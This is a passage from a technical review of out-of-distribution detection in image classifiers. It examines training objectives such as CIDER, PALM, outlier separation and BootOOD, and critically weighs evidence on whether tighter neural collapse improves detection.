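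Their L2 norms also differ, at 6.9 and 3.5. If the ImageNet network that Liu and Qin tested had followed this pattern, the L2 norm should have done better than L1, but it did worse. The weak, spread-out activity may therefore be specific to some networks.

NAN does worse than KNN on textures, with an AUROC of 88.09% compared with 94.24% on the ImageNet benchmark. Park and colleagues explain that NAN is still a form of classifier confidence and can be overconfident on far-OOD inputs. Dividing KNN's distance by NAN improved the average on both benchmarks.

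The evidence on CIFAR-10 is just as mixed. The norm did not improve NCI on a ResNet-18, which Liu and Qin attribute to the L1 norm not capturing how close OOD features were to the origin. They call such cases rare, but Yu and colleagues had the same difficulty with the last block of their ResNet-18. Park and colleagues, with a third ResNet-18, reached 92.40% using the L1 norm alone. The OOD datasets and the training differed between studies. The architecture and the training images are evidently not enough to predict whether the norm will work.

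Training can make the norm more reliable. Haas (2023), in *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization*, reports that the norm becomes a much better signal if the network scales its features to unit length during training but not at test time. Müller and Hein, who found models that violate the basic assumption behind NAN, also suggest that norm-based detectors may need special training.

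## Training objectives that produce compact clusters on a sphere

Most of the detectors so far use whatever geometry ordinary training produces. Other methods train the network with a loss that directly rewards tight clusters and wide gaps between them. This requires retraining or fine-tuning the network. It also makes comparisons harder to interpret, because two methods may differ in training length or data as well as in geometry.

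*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIDER, a method of this kind that needs only labelled ID images.

### How CIDER places classes on a sphere

CIDER adds a small network, the projection head, which maps each feature h to a 128-dimensional vector. Scaling that vector to length 1 gives the embedding z, a point on the unit sphere. This scaling keeps only the vector's direction, so a score on these embeddings has the same problem with short features as any other cosine score.

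Each class c has a prototype q_c, also a unit vector. CIDER models the embeddings of the class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. Its density is proportional to exp(κ q_c · z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. If all classes are equally common and share one κ, the probability of class c given z is a softmax:

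P(c | z) = exp(q_c · z / τ) / Σ_j exp(q_j · z / τ), with τ = 1/κ

Ming and colleagues set τ to 0.1. The compactness loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y_i over N training examples:

L_comp = −(1/N) Σ_i log P(y_i | z_i)

This loss is ordinary cross-entropy with prototypes in place of weight vectors. It pulls embeddings toward their prototypes less strongly than its name suggests. With three prototypes 120° apart, an embedding 30° from its own prototype and 90° from the next one has a loss of only about 0.0002. The loss is small when an embedding is much closer to its own prototype than to the others, even if it is not very close to its own.

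The dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart:

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [ 1/(C−1) · Σ_{j≠i} exp(q_i · q_j / τ) ]

CIDER minimises L_dis + λL_comp, with λ = 2 by default.

### Why three prototypes settle 120 degrees apart

The minimum of the dispersion loss follows from two inequalities. First, the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, so L_dis is at least the average cosine between prototypes divided by τ. Second, the squared length of the sum of the prototypes cannot be negative, so that average cosine is at least −1/(C−1), by the calculation given earlier for the simplex. Together they give

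L_dis ≥ −1/((C−1)τ)

Both inequalities become equalities only if all the cosines are equal and the prototypes sum to zero. Three prototypes on a circle must then be 120° apart, so every cosine is −1/2. At τ = 0.1, the loss for this arrangement is −5. If two of the prototypes move closer together, so that the angles become 100°, 130° and 130°, the loss rises to −3.76.

Prototypes that could move freely would therefore form the simplex of NC2, provided the sphere has enough dimensions. A 128-dimensional head has room for up to 129 classes. But CIDER's prototypes follow the data. After each embedding z of class c, the update is

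q_c ← αq_c + (1−α)z, rescaled to length 1

The dispersion loss affects the network only through the embeddings that have just entered this average, so it spreads out the image embeddings rather than the prototypes themselves. When Ming and colleagues let gradient descent move the prototypes directly, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was about five points worse and the results depended more on the prototypes' starting values.

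At test time, the default score is KNN, with k = 100 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for CIFAR-100.

### CIDER and supervised contrastive training

The main comparison is with the supervised contrastive loss, SupCon, which has no prototypes. It pulls together examples of the same class within a batch and pushes apart those of different classes. Two earlier detectors, SSD+ with Mahalanobis distance and KNN+ with nearest neighbours, use networks trained with SupCon.

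Ming and colleagues measured average angles, in degrees, on the CIFAR-10 test set. The last column shows how much farther OOD embeddings lie from their nearest prototype than ID embeddings do, averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Training loss | Between prototypes | Embedding to own prototype | Extra angle for OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2 | 24.5 | 12.0 |
| SupCon | 75.5 | 22.1 | 29.9 |
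| CIDER | 87.5 | 21.4 | 42.5 |

CIDER spread the classes farther apart than SupCon did, but made each class only slightly more compact. Its angle between classes, 87.5°, is still below the 96° of a ten-class simplex. The measure does not subtract the global mean, which may make cross-entropy look worse than it is, since an offset shared by all classes shrinks the angles between them.

The extra 12.6° over SupCon made little difference to detection on CIFAR-10. CIDER's average AUROC was 97.26%, compared with 97.22% for KNN+ and 97.38% for SSD+. Scores this high left little room for improvement. The effect was clearer on the harder CIFAR-100 benchmark, where replacing SupCon with CIDER, using a ResNet-34 and the same KNN score, lowered average FPR95 from 60.22% to 46.89% and raised AUROC from 86.14% to 87.67%.

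The ablation suggests that dispersion matters less consistently than these averages imply. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-100 as percentages. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 consist mostly of scenes.

| Loss | House numbers | LSUN | Textures | iSUN | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 91.33 | 85.75 | 87.21 | 84.45 | 79.63 | 85.67 |
| Dispersion only | 46.48 | 69.81 | 44.26 | 54.99 | 54.76 | 54.06 |
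| Both | 95.16 | 96.33 | 90.42 | 82.98 | 73.43 | 87.67 |

Ming and colleagues call dispersion the key to strong detection. It added two points on average, but the whole gain came from LSUN. Across the other datasets, dispersion lowered the average slightly, from 85.7% to 85.5%, and it made results worse on iSUN and Places365. On Places365, the full method did worse than softmax confidence on an ordinary network (74.21%).

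CIDER did not measurably reduce classification accuracy. A linear classifier trained on its features reached 75.35% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.11% for SupCon and 74.59% for cross-entropy. It required more training, with 500 passes through the data compared with 200 for the cross-entropy network. Ming and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet classes for only ten passes, and in that experiment CIDER outperformed SupCon on all four OOD datasets.

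*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies the same kind of compactness loss to time series. It trains two encoders with this loss, one for the signal over time and one for its frequencies, and relies only on competition between prototypes in the loss to separate the classes.

### Several prototypes per class

A single prototype may represent a varied class poorly. Suppose half the images of a class have embeddings at 0° on a circle and half at 60°. A single prototype would sit at 30° and pull both groups towards it. An OOD input that mixes features of the two groups might also land at 30°, where training examples would surround it. With a prototype for each group, the groups can stay where they are, and the OOD input would be 30° from the nearest prototype.

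Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply this idea in PALM, which gives every class six prototypes. It also needs only labelled ID images. The single exponential for class c in CIDER's softmax becomes a weighted sum over the prototypes q_{c,k} of that class:

Σ_k w_k exp(q_{c,k} · z / τ)

The weights w_k reflect how close the example is to each prototype. PALM keeps the five largest weights and sets the sixth to zero. A second loss pulls the prototypes of a class together and pushes those of different classes apart, so the groups within a class stay distinct but near each other. Using several prototypes per class therefore preserves differences within the class that complete NC1 would erase.

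Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and averaged over the same five OOD datasets:

| Training and score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER, KNN | 89.34 | 40.85 |
| PALM, KNN | 92.09 | 30.23 |
| PALM, Mahalanobis | 93.82 | 28.02 |

PALM's headline gain of 12.83 points in FPR95 comes from changing both the training and the score. With KNN for both methods, the gain is 10.6 points. PALM's largest gain in AUROC was on Places365 (82.32% against CIDER's 74.87%, both with KNN), the dataset where dispersion had hurt CIDER most. The CIDER network in this comparison had an FPR95 six points better than the one Ming and colleagues reported, so differences of a few points between papers may not mean much.

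The ablation supports using several prototypes, because performance rose with their number and was worst with one. Lu and colleagues also show that ID embeddings lie closer to their nearest prototype under PALM than under CIDER, but this is weaker evidence, because having six prototypes to choose from instead of one shortens that distance even if the embeddings are no tighter. Their main comparison reports only detection, so it does not show whether PALM lowers accuracy.

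PALM also works without class labels. With prototypes learned from unlabelled CIFAR-100 images, it averaged 88.07% AUROC.

The number of prototypes is still set by hand, and the same number may not suit every class. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) chooses a number for each class by fitting Gaussian mixtures and applying a statistical criterion that penalises complexity. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) lets the number change during training, on the grounds that a fixed number is wasteful for simple classes and too small for complex ones. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) replaces the sphere with hyperbolic space and uses a hierarchy of the training classes.

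### A separation loss for real outliers

CIDER and PALM arrange the familiar classes and leave unfamiliar inputs to land where they may. Another approach trains on examples of unfamiliar inputs as well. The standard method, outlier exposure, collects auxiliary images from outside the training classes and trains the network to assign them equal probability for every class:

L_OE = −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c

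This loss constrains the outputs but not the features. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a separation loss on the feature h of each outlier:

L_sep = (1/C) Σ_c |cos(h, w_c)|

The loss is zero only if h is orthogonal to every weight vector. In the running example, the loss is 0.67 for E, which lies in the plane of the class means. It is 0.47 for D and zero for a feature along the third axis. Training therefore pushes outliers out of the plane, where a residual score could detect them.

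The absolute value is essential because, under NC2 and NC3, the weight vectors have equal length and sum to zero. The plain cosines would therefore average to zero for every feature, and the loss would have no effect. The separation loss also applies to each outlier individually, so it is stricter than NC5, which concerns only the average OOD feature.

A clustering loss, −cos(h, w_y), pulls each ID feature towards the weight vector of its class y. Wu and colleagues first train with cross-entropy so that collapse can develop, then add the other losses. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers were 300,000 images drawn at random from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures. The table shows the effect of each term on a WideResNet-40-2, averaged over five OOD datasets (AUROC / FPR95 in per cent):

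| Loss, in addition to cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.02 / 3.36 | 92.21 / 37.77 |
| Outlier exposure + clustering | 98.96 / 3.62 | 91.22 / 39.91 |
| Outlier exposure + separation | 99.00 / 2.65 | 93.42 / 33.30 |
| All three | 98.93 / 2.49 | 94.00 / 29.47 |

Tighter clustering alone made detection slightly worse, but it helped once the separation loss had moved the outliers elsewhere. Detection on CIFAR-10 had little room to improve.

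The test score adds the average absolute cosine to softmax confidence, but most of the benefit comes from training. With softmax confidence alone as the score, the trained model had an FPR95 of 29.96% on CIFAR-100. Using angle instead of distance in training mattered more than adding the cosine to the score. A version that pushed outliers away from the weight vectors in Euclidean distance had an FPR95 of 43.20%, worse than outlier exposure alone.

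The separation loss needs dimensions that the weight vectors do not already occupy. On ImageNet, with outliers from a larger version of the dataset, it lowered average FPR95 from 59.66% to 56.73% for a ResNet-50. For a ViT-B/16, which has fewer feature coordinates than classes, it fell from 57.51% to 56.88%. A CIFAR-100 network with 64 feature coordinates also improved by only about two points.

The evidence that the outliers moved into new dimensions is mixed. For OOD inputs not used in training, the average cosine with the weight vector of the predicted class fell from 0.47 in an ordinary network to almost zero. But the cosine with the class means was still 0.31, so the features were far from orthogonal to those means. Wu and colleagues also measured the error in reconstructing a feature from the weight vectors. The gap in this error between OOD and ID inputs was 0.43 with their losses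 and 0.42 with outlier exposure alone, which suggests that the older method already moved outliers out of the span of the weight vectors to nearly the same degree.

Results differ on how much the method lowers accuracy. Wu and colleagues report 76.10% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, compared with 76.04% for outlier exposure. When *BootOOD* reran the method with a ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 95.22% to 86.06% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.19% to 54.39% on CIFAR-100. *BootOOD* lists this rerun under methods without outlier data in one table and under methods with it in another, so the training may have differed from the original.

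Results from networks trained with outliers depend on how well those outliers represent the test outliers, so they are not comparable with results from CIDER, PALM or any other method trained on ID data alone.

### BootOOD and outliers made from familiar features

*BootOOD* avoids the need to collect outliers by making them from ID features. It takes the features h_i and h_j of two images from different classes and mixes them:

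h_mix = λh_i + (1−λ)h_j, with λ between 0 and 1

Under neural collapse, the mixture is always shorter than the originals. If the centred class means have length m and pairwise cosine cos θ, the mixture of two of them has squared length

m² [1 − 2λ(1−λ)(1 − cos θ)]

In the running example, the point halfway between μ_1 and μ_2 is (2.5, 4.33, 0), which has length 5, while the means themselves have length 10. The halfway point shrinks less when there are more classes, and with a hundred classes in a simplex it keeps about 70% of the length.

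These mixtures stand in for near-OOD inputs that combine traits of several known classes. The training has two phases:

1. Train an ordinary classifier until its features collapse, and record the centre of the ID features and their average distance from it.
2. Continue training while an auxiliary head and a regression loss push the mixtures onto a few shells closer to the centre. A separation loss like that of Wu and colleagues discourages the mixtures from aligning with the class weights.

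The paper argues that a shorter length is easier to achieve than orthogonality when an OOD input resembles the training classes. The auxiliary head is not used at test time.

The published algorithm doesn't quite match this account. It scales each mixture to unit length before applying the radius losses, which removes the length those losses are supposed to control. It also draws the target shell at random, so the auxiliary head has no information to predict it from.

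The results raise a similar doubt. The table gives near-OOD AUROC (%) for three scores on ResNet-18 networks trained with BootOOD and, from the paper's main comparison, for the best post-hoc score on an ordinary network.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BootOOD, feature norm | 92.40 | 43.09 | 74.75 |
| BootOOD, entropy | 88.32 | 83.09 | 82.95 |
| BootOOD, softmax confidence | 89.17 | 82.31 | 84.16 |
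| Ordinary network, best post-hoc score | 91.52 | 81.56 | 83.34 |

In *BootOOD*, the feature norm was the best score on CIFAR-10 but worse than chance on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is hard to reconcile with the paper's own plot, where CIFAR-100 test images have clearly longer features than OOD images. The headline results use a different score for each dataset, with the norm for CIFAR-10, entropy for CIFAR-100 and softmax confidence for the third dataset. *BootOOD* says the scores were chosen using only ID validation images, but those images alone cannot show which score best separates them from OOD inputs.

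A fairer test uses the same score with and without BootOOD training. With softmax confidence, the training raised near-OOD AUROC from 87.68% to 89.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.34% to 84.16% on ImageNet-200. It therefore seems to help a little on near-OOD inputs, though perhaps not through the norm. On far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200, AUROC with the same score fell from 90.13% to 89.32%.

In the CIFAR-100 ablation, removing the radius losses lowered AUROC by 4.2%, while removing the separation loss lowered it by 0.7%. Skipping the first phase lowered it by 2.6%, which fits the paper's argument that the class clusters should stabilize before outliers are added to training.

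With BootOOD, accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 95.22% to 95.08%, but rose from 77.19% to 78.89% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.37% to 86.60% on ImageNet-200. The gains may come partly from the extra training, since the networks started from already trained classifiers.

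## Whether tighter collapse causes better detection

CIDER, PALM and the separation loss are all based on the idea that compact classes make unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise. But neural collapse alone is not enough to cause good detection, because NC1 to NC4 describe only the features of training data. A network can satisfy all four exactly and still place an OOD input anywhere in feature space.

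### Two networks that agree on every training image

Take a fully collapsed network with feature map h, and an OOD input u. Let b be a smooth function that equals 1 at u and 0 at every training image. For any point v in feature space, define a second feature map

h′(x) = h(x) + b(x)(v − h(u))

The two maps are identical on the training images, so both networks have the same loss, the same class means and the same value of any collapse measure computed on the training set. At u, however, the second map gives v. In the running example, choosing v = μ_1 = (10, 0, 0) gives u the same value as a perfect example of class 1 on every score described so far. Choosing v = (0, 0, 0) gives u a norm of zero and a distance of 10 from each mean, so the norm and distance scores flag it easily.

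Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an isolated bump, but collapse does not imply this. Arguing that tighter collapse causes better detection therefore requires an extra assumption about how trained networks treat inputs they were not trained on.

One candidate is limited sensitivity, which means that a small change in the input can change the feature only a little:

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

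Suppose an OOD input is at distance r from both a training image of class 1 and one of class 2. Under full collapse, its feature must lie within Lr of both μ_1 and μ_2. These means are 17.3 apart, so Lr must be at least 8.66. If Lr equals 8.66, the feature must be the midpoint of the two means, and its norm is half of theirs.

For an OOD input that is close to images of only one class, the same inequality hurts detection because it forces the feature close to that class mean. It also barely constrains the features of inputs far from all the training images, so one of those features could still land on a class mean. A lower limit on sensitivity would prevent this by keeping the features of different inputs apart, but full collapse violates any such limit because it maps different images of one class to the same point.

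Kang and colleagues use low-rank layers to explain why OOD features have small norms. These layers are another candidate, but only if OOD inputs do have little component along the few directions that each layer responds to.

The most direct argument for tight clusters assumes that OOD features stay spread out. Suppose a detector accepts any feature within distance ε of a class mean, and the density of OOD features in the p-dimensional feature space is nowhere higher than m. The share of OOD inputs that it accepts is then at most

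C · m · V_p · ε^p

where V_p is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Tighter clusters allow a smaller ε. Halving it divides this limit by 8 in three dimensions and by far more in 512. The argument works only if m stays the same while ε shrinks, so training has to tighten the familiar classes without also gathering OOD features around the means. NC5 would not guarantee this, since it concerns only the average OOD feature.

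A few invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose ID features typically lie at distance 1 from their class mean and OOD features at distance 4 from the nearest one. Further training then halves the ID distance:

| Effect of further training | ID distance | OOD distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tightens ID features only | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Tightens both equally | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
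| Tightens OOD features more | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If the class means stay fixed, NC1 falls to a quarter of its value in each of the last three rows, but detection would improve in one, stay the same in another and worsen in the third.

To find out which of these happens in practice, researchers have compared separately trained networks, followed networks during training, and deliberately changed how tightly features cluster. Only the last method can show whether tighter clustering causes better detection, and only if the change affects little else in the network.

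### Networks of different widths

*Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues, 2024) compared networks of different widths. As a network gets wider, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the width at which it can just fit all the training data), and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent.

They first analysed a linear classifier fitted by least squares to n Gaussian examples, using p of the available input coordinates. An ideal detector's output would be confident on ID inputs and close to 0.5 on OOD inputs, and the OOD risk is the expected squared distance from that ideal. They prove upper and lower bounds on it that contain the factor

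p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2, and n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2

With 1,000 examples, the factor is about 1 at p = 500, 110 at p = 990, 111 at p = 1,010 and 1 again at p = 2,000. The risk therefore peaks near p = 1,000, where the classifier can only just fit the data. This model learns no features, so it can explain a peak in the error but not an effect of collapse.

Ben Ammar and colleagues scrambled 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, which makes the double descent peak easier to see. They trained each network from five random starts, and the convolutional ones for 4,000 passes through the data. Detection performance usually showed double descent too, especially with scores that use the logits.

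Wider networks were not always better detectors. To explain the exceptions, the paper compares collapse in a narrow network, at its best width below the threshold, with collapse in the widest one. The first column below is the narrow network's NC1 metric divided by the wide network's, so a value above 1 means the wide network had collapsed further. The last two columns give the AUROC in per cent for the narrow network and then the wide one, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set.

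| Architecture | NC1, narrow / wide | Accuracy, wide / narrow | Softmax confidence | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.88 | 0.99 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 72.4 → 70.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.96 | 1.08 | 71.2 → 75.4 | 69.9 → 75.3 |
| Swin | 1.70 | 1.07 | 61.9 → 65.4 | 62.6 → 68.1 |
| ViT | 2.32 | 0.89 | 65.2 → 63.0 | 66.3 → 67.4 |

Ben Ammar and colleagues conclude that collapse tracks detection better than accuracy does. The ViT results suggest that this depends on the detection score. Collapse increased most in the ViT, and detection with NECO improved, but accuracy fell and detection with softmax confidence got worse. In all four architectures, detection with NECO changed in the same direction as collapse, while detection with softmax confidence changed in the same direction as accuracy. This pattern is plausible because NECO measures the geometry directly, but four architectures are too few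 to establish it.

This is also only a correlation, because width changes the number of feature coordinates, the accuracy and how much the network memorises, as well as the degree of collapse. Some of the measured collapse also comes from memorising the scrambled labels, since a network that fits a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" has to move the photograph's feature towards the cat mean.

### Following one network through training

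Tracking a single network during training keeps the architecture and data fixed. But as collapse deepens, accuracy and confidence also rise and feature lengths change, so it is hard to say which of these affects detection.

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, argue that collapse can even destroy a useful signal. This is the published version of the 2023 work on feature norms mentioned earlier. Together, NC1 and NC2 give all training features the same length. The argument starts from a lower limit on cross-entropy. If no feature is longer than ρ, the average loss satisfies

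loss ≥ log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−ρ ‖W‖ √C/(C − 1)))

and it reaches the limit only if every feature has length ρ and the classes form a simplex. In an ordinary training run, the lengths did become more alike over time. On this account, the norm gradually loses information about individual images and can no longer show how familiar an input is.

The pressure towards equal lengths is weak once the classes are well separated. In the toy classifier, the loss for a feature at a class mean is about 0.0000006. Halving the feature's length raises the loss to only 0.001.

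The argument also has a gap. Haas and colleagues write that the loss promotes equal norms for all inputs, but training applies it only to training inputs. Equal ID norms are a problem only if OOD features have the same length. If all ID features had length 10 and OOD features had length 3, the norm would be an excellent score. They found that ID features tend to be longer in ordinary networks, but the difference was too small for the norm to detect OOD inputs as well as other scores do.

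### Scaling features to unit length during training

The same group had earlier reported that faster collapse and better detection go together. In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) divided each feature vector by its length before the final layer of a ResNet. The change made the network collapse earlier and substantially improved detection on an existing benchmark, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, with comparable accuracy and a small fraction of the benchmark's training time. It also improved the worst result among networks with different random initializations.

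That detector also scaled features to unit length at test time and fitted Gaussian distributions to them. The improvement is consistent with tight clusters helping a density score. But scaling also speeds up training in general and changes the space in which the detector measures density. The 2022 paper explicitly does not claim that collapse is the only mechanism, and the later paper calls the connection to collapse unclear.

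In the later method, the network still scales features to unit length during training, but the detection score is a feature's length before scaling. Haas and colleagues describe this as decoupling the norm from the direction. The final layer receives only unit vectors, so the raw features no longer need equal lengths for the loss to reach its minimum.

They also explain why the raw lengths should reflect familiarity. Let z be the raw feature and g the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Rescaling z does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along z, and a gradient step of size η changes the squared length to

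‖z − ηg‖² = ‖z‖² + η²‖g‖²

Each such step makes the feature slightly longer. A feature of length 10 that moves sideways by 1 ends up with length 10.05. Features that training has moved a lot should therefore be long. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the test images whose features had changed the most also had the longest features at the end.

The calculation is exact only if training moves the feature directly. But training moves the weights, and an update computed on other images can push a feature in any direction, including inwards. Weight decay also counteracts the growth in length. Haas and colleagues connect length with familiarity by adding that weight updates favour patterns shared by many images, but they acknowledge that this link may not hold for every model or dataset.

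A ResNet-18 trained this way for only 60 passes through CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 97.4% and CIFAR-100 images with 88.7%. Its classification accuracy was 92.6%. A ResNet-50 reached 98.6% and 90.4% after 100 passes, with an accuracy of 94.1%. Several other methods in the comparison did better, but some of them used several hundred more passes, larger models or ensembles.

The 2022 detector relies on the tight clusters of feature directions, while the later one relies on feature lengths. Suppose two images of class 1 have raw features (10, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0). After scaling, both become (1, 0, 0), so their directions have collapsed perfectly, but their original lengths still differ by 6. Haas and colleagues say that collapse is not necessary for the later method.

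### Layers with different degrees of collapse

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) make the stronger claim that more collapse improves detection but makes features less useful for learning new classes. They started by comparing layers within one VGG17, a convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse detected OOD inputs better, with a correlation of 0.77.

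They then built networks with two differently collapsed parts. An encoder produces features that should transfer to new tasks. A small network called a projector processes them further, and a classifier uses its output. Several choices reduce collapse in the encoder, including a penalty on features that lie too close together:

L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log(min_{i≠n} ‖z̄_n − z̄_i‖)

Here z̄_n is the encoder feature of example n scaled to unit length, and N is the number of examples in the batch. The penalty grows without limit as any two features approach each other.

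These experiments measure detection error as FPR95, computed with the energy score and averaged over eight OOD datasets. They therefore test how well a score based on logits detects OOD inputs at a single threshold, and don't test scores based on distances or angles.

| Network | NC1 metric, encoder / projector | FPR95 (%), encoder / projector |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 / 0.39 | 87.6 / 65.1 |
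| ResNet-18 | 1.76 / 0.34 | 86.2 / 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.77 / 2.75 | 90.9 / 83.2 |

The projector was more collapsed than the encoder and detected OOD inputs better in all three networks. The encoder's features transferred better to the OOD datasets. A new classifier trained on those datasets' own classes had an average error of 41.9% with VGG17's encoder features and 66.4% with its projector features.

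The comparison supports using different layers for the two tasks, but it does not isolate the effect of collapse. The projector comes later in the network than the encoder, and its features separated the ID classes better. For VGG17, the error on ID images was 12.6% at the projector and 15.5% at the encoder. Better logits for ID images could lower the FPR95 even if compactness had no direct effect.

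### Imposing a simplex

Harun and colleagues also intervened on the projector itself. They replaced its trainable weights with fixed ones that form a simplex, and scaled its output to unit length. For a layer of width D, the fixed matrix in its standard form is

√(D/(D − 1)) · (I − 11ᵀ/D)

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a vector of ones. Multiplying a vector by this matrix subtracts the average coordinate from every coordinate and then rescales the result slightly, by about 0.1% at a width of 512. It hardly changes the distance between two vectors with the same average coordinate. The matrix therefore does not itself pull examples of a class together, and its D columns do not correspond to the C classes. Any extra collapse must come from how the rest of the network adapts to it.

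Compared with ordinary networks, the full method lowered FPR95 from 94.9% to 65.1% for VGG17 and from 97.4% to 69.7% for ResNet-18. These baselines were practically no better than chance at that threshold, so the gain may be smaller for a network whose energy score already works. For ViT-Tiny, FPR95 fell from 90.2% to 83.2% even though collapse became slightly weaker, with the NC1 metric rising from 2.47 to 2.75.

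The variants of VGG17 allow a closer test, because they share most of their design:

| Version of VGG17 | NC1 metric | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed projector, two layers, wider | 0.320 | 69.7 |
| Fixed projector, one layer | 0.375 | 87.4 |
| Fixed projector, two layers (full method) | 0.393 | 65.1 |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0 |
| Fixed projector without unit-length output | 0.579 | 68.9 |
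| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 94.9 |

Some pairs of versions fit the claim that tighter collapse improves detection. Fixing the projector's weights tightened the clusters and lowered the error by 8.9 points. Scaling the output to unit length also tightened them and lowered the error by 3.8 points. But the tightest clusters did not give the best detection. The one-layer projector had almost the same NC1 value as the full method, yet its error was 22 points higher. Among the five versions with a projector, a lower NC1 value does not tend to go with a lower error. The fixed projector evidently helps, but the degree of collapse does not explain how much.

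The simplex property does not explain the difference in error between the two projectors. The wider projector's error was 18 points lower than the one-layer projector's, even though it was slightly farther from a simplex by the paper's NC2 metric (0.667 versus 0.649, where lower means closer).

The theory in the paper concerns the encoder penalty. Harun and colleagues prove that if every class shrinks to a point, the differential entropy of the features goes to minus infinity. A single Gaussian cluster shows why. With standard deviation σ in each of p directions, its entropy is

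(p/2) log(2πe σ²)

Each halving of σ lowers the entropy by p log 2, which is about 355 for 512 directions. Rewarding high entropy therefore prevents complete collapse. The result covers only ID features, so it does not show how collapse affects OOD detection. Harun and colleagues call for a deeper theoretical account of this link.

### When CenterLoss made detection worse

The preprint *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, May 2026) reports the opposite effect. It compares a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each feature and its class centre. CenterLoss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distances from 2.5 to 7.5 but lowered average AUROC from 0.9483 to 0.9366.

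The detector combines features from an early and a late part of the network. It calculates a Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features, the highest cosine with a class mean and the entropy of the softmax output. A small network then turns these into one score. Ray trained this small network on ID images, random noise and 5,000 house-number images.

| AUROC | House numbers | Part of CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
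|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CenterLoss | 0.9163 | 0.8955 | 0.9980 | 0.9366 |
| Without CenterLoss | 0.9372 | 0.9079 | 1.0000 | 0.9483 |

Both rows come from one random seed. Ray repeated the version with CenterLoss on five seeds, and its average ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.012, roughly the same as the reported effect of 0.0117. The run without CenterLoss scored higher than all five, but if CenterLoss made no difference, that would still happen one time in six.

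The average also includes two kinds of OOD input that the detector was trained on, although Ray tested on house numbers that were not among the 5,000 training images. This makes the absolute scores hard to compare with those of a detector trained without OOD data. It affects the comparison between the two rows less, because both had the same advantage. In a separate run with CenterLoss, leaving the house numbers out of this training raised the average slightly, to 0.9377, and raised AUROC on house numbers from 0.9163 to 0.9222. The preprint's text describes both changes as declines, which contradicts its table.

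CIFAR-100 provides the best evidence for the claim, because the detector was not trained on any of its images. The result without CenterLoss, 0.9079, is 3.8 standard deviations above the five-seed average with it, 0.8930. The seed alone is unlikely to explain that gap, although the 0.9079 comes from a single run on one small dataset. Ray also removed the CIFAR-100 classes that most resemble CIFAR-10, so the result is weak evidence about the hardest OOD inputs.

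Ray suggests two explanations. One is that tighter clusters leave less room between classes for OOD features, but this is hard to reconcile with the higher ratio of between-class to within-class distances. The other, more plausible explanation is that the covariance matrix becomes unstable. If every cluster shrank evenly and OOD features stayed put, Mahalanobis distance would separate the two better, because it measures distance relative to the spread of ID features. But Ray adds 0.00001 to each variance to keep the calculation stable, which limits this improvement in directions where the variance is very small. Suppose ID features have a variance of 0.0000001 in some direction, and an OOD feature deviates by 0.001. Its contribution to the squared distance should be 10, but the added constant reduces it to about 0.1. In that case the information would still be in the features, and a different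 score could recover it.

### What would reconcile the results

The results may conflict partly because the studies use different scores. Tight clusters of directions should help an angle or density score, while equal lengths remove information from a norm score, and very small variances can make a Mahalanobis distance unstable. Harun and colleagues used energy, which depends on both direction and length. A finding about collapse with one score may not hold for another.

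The effect of tighter collapse may also depend on the starting point. Harun and colleagues' baselines detected almost nothing, so they had much room to improve. Ray's network already had an average AUROC of about 0.95 before CenterLoss was added. Detection could improve as loose clusters tighten, then level off or decline as they tighten further. This would fit both studies and would also fit the VGG17 results, where the tightest projector did not give the best detection.

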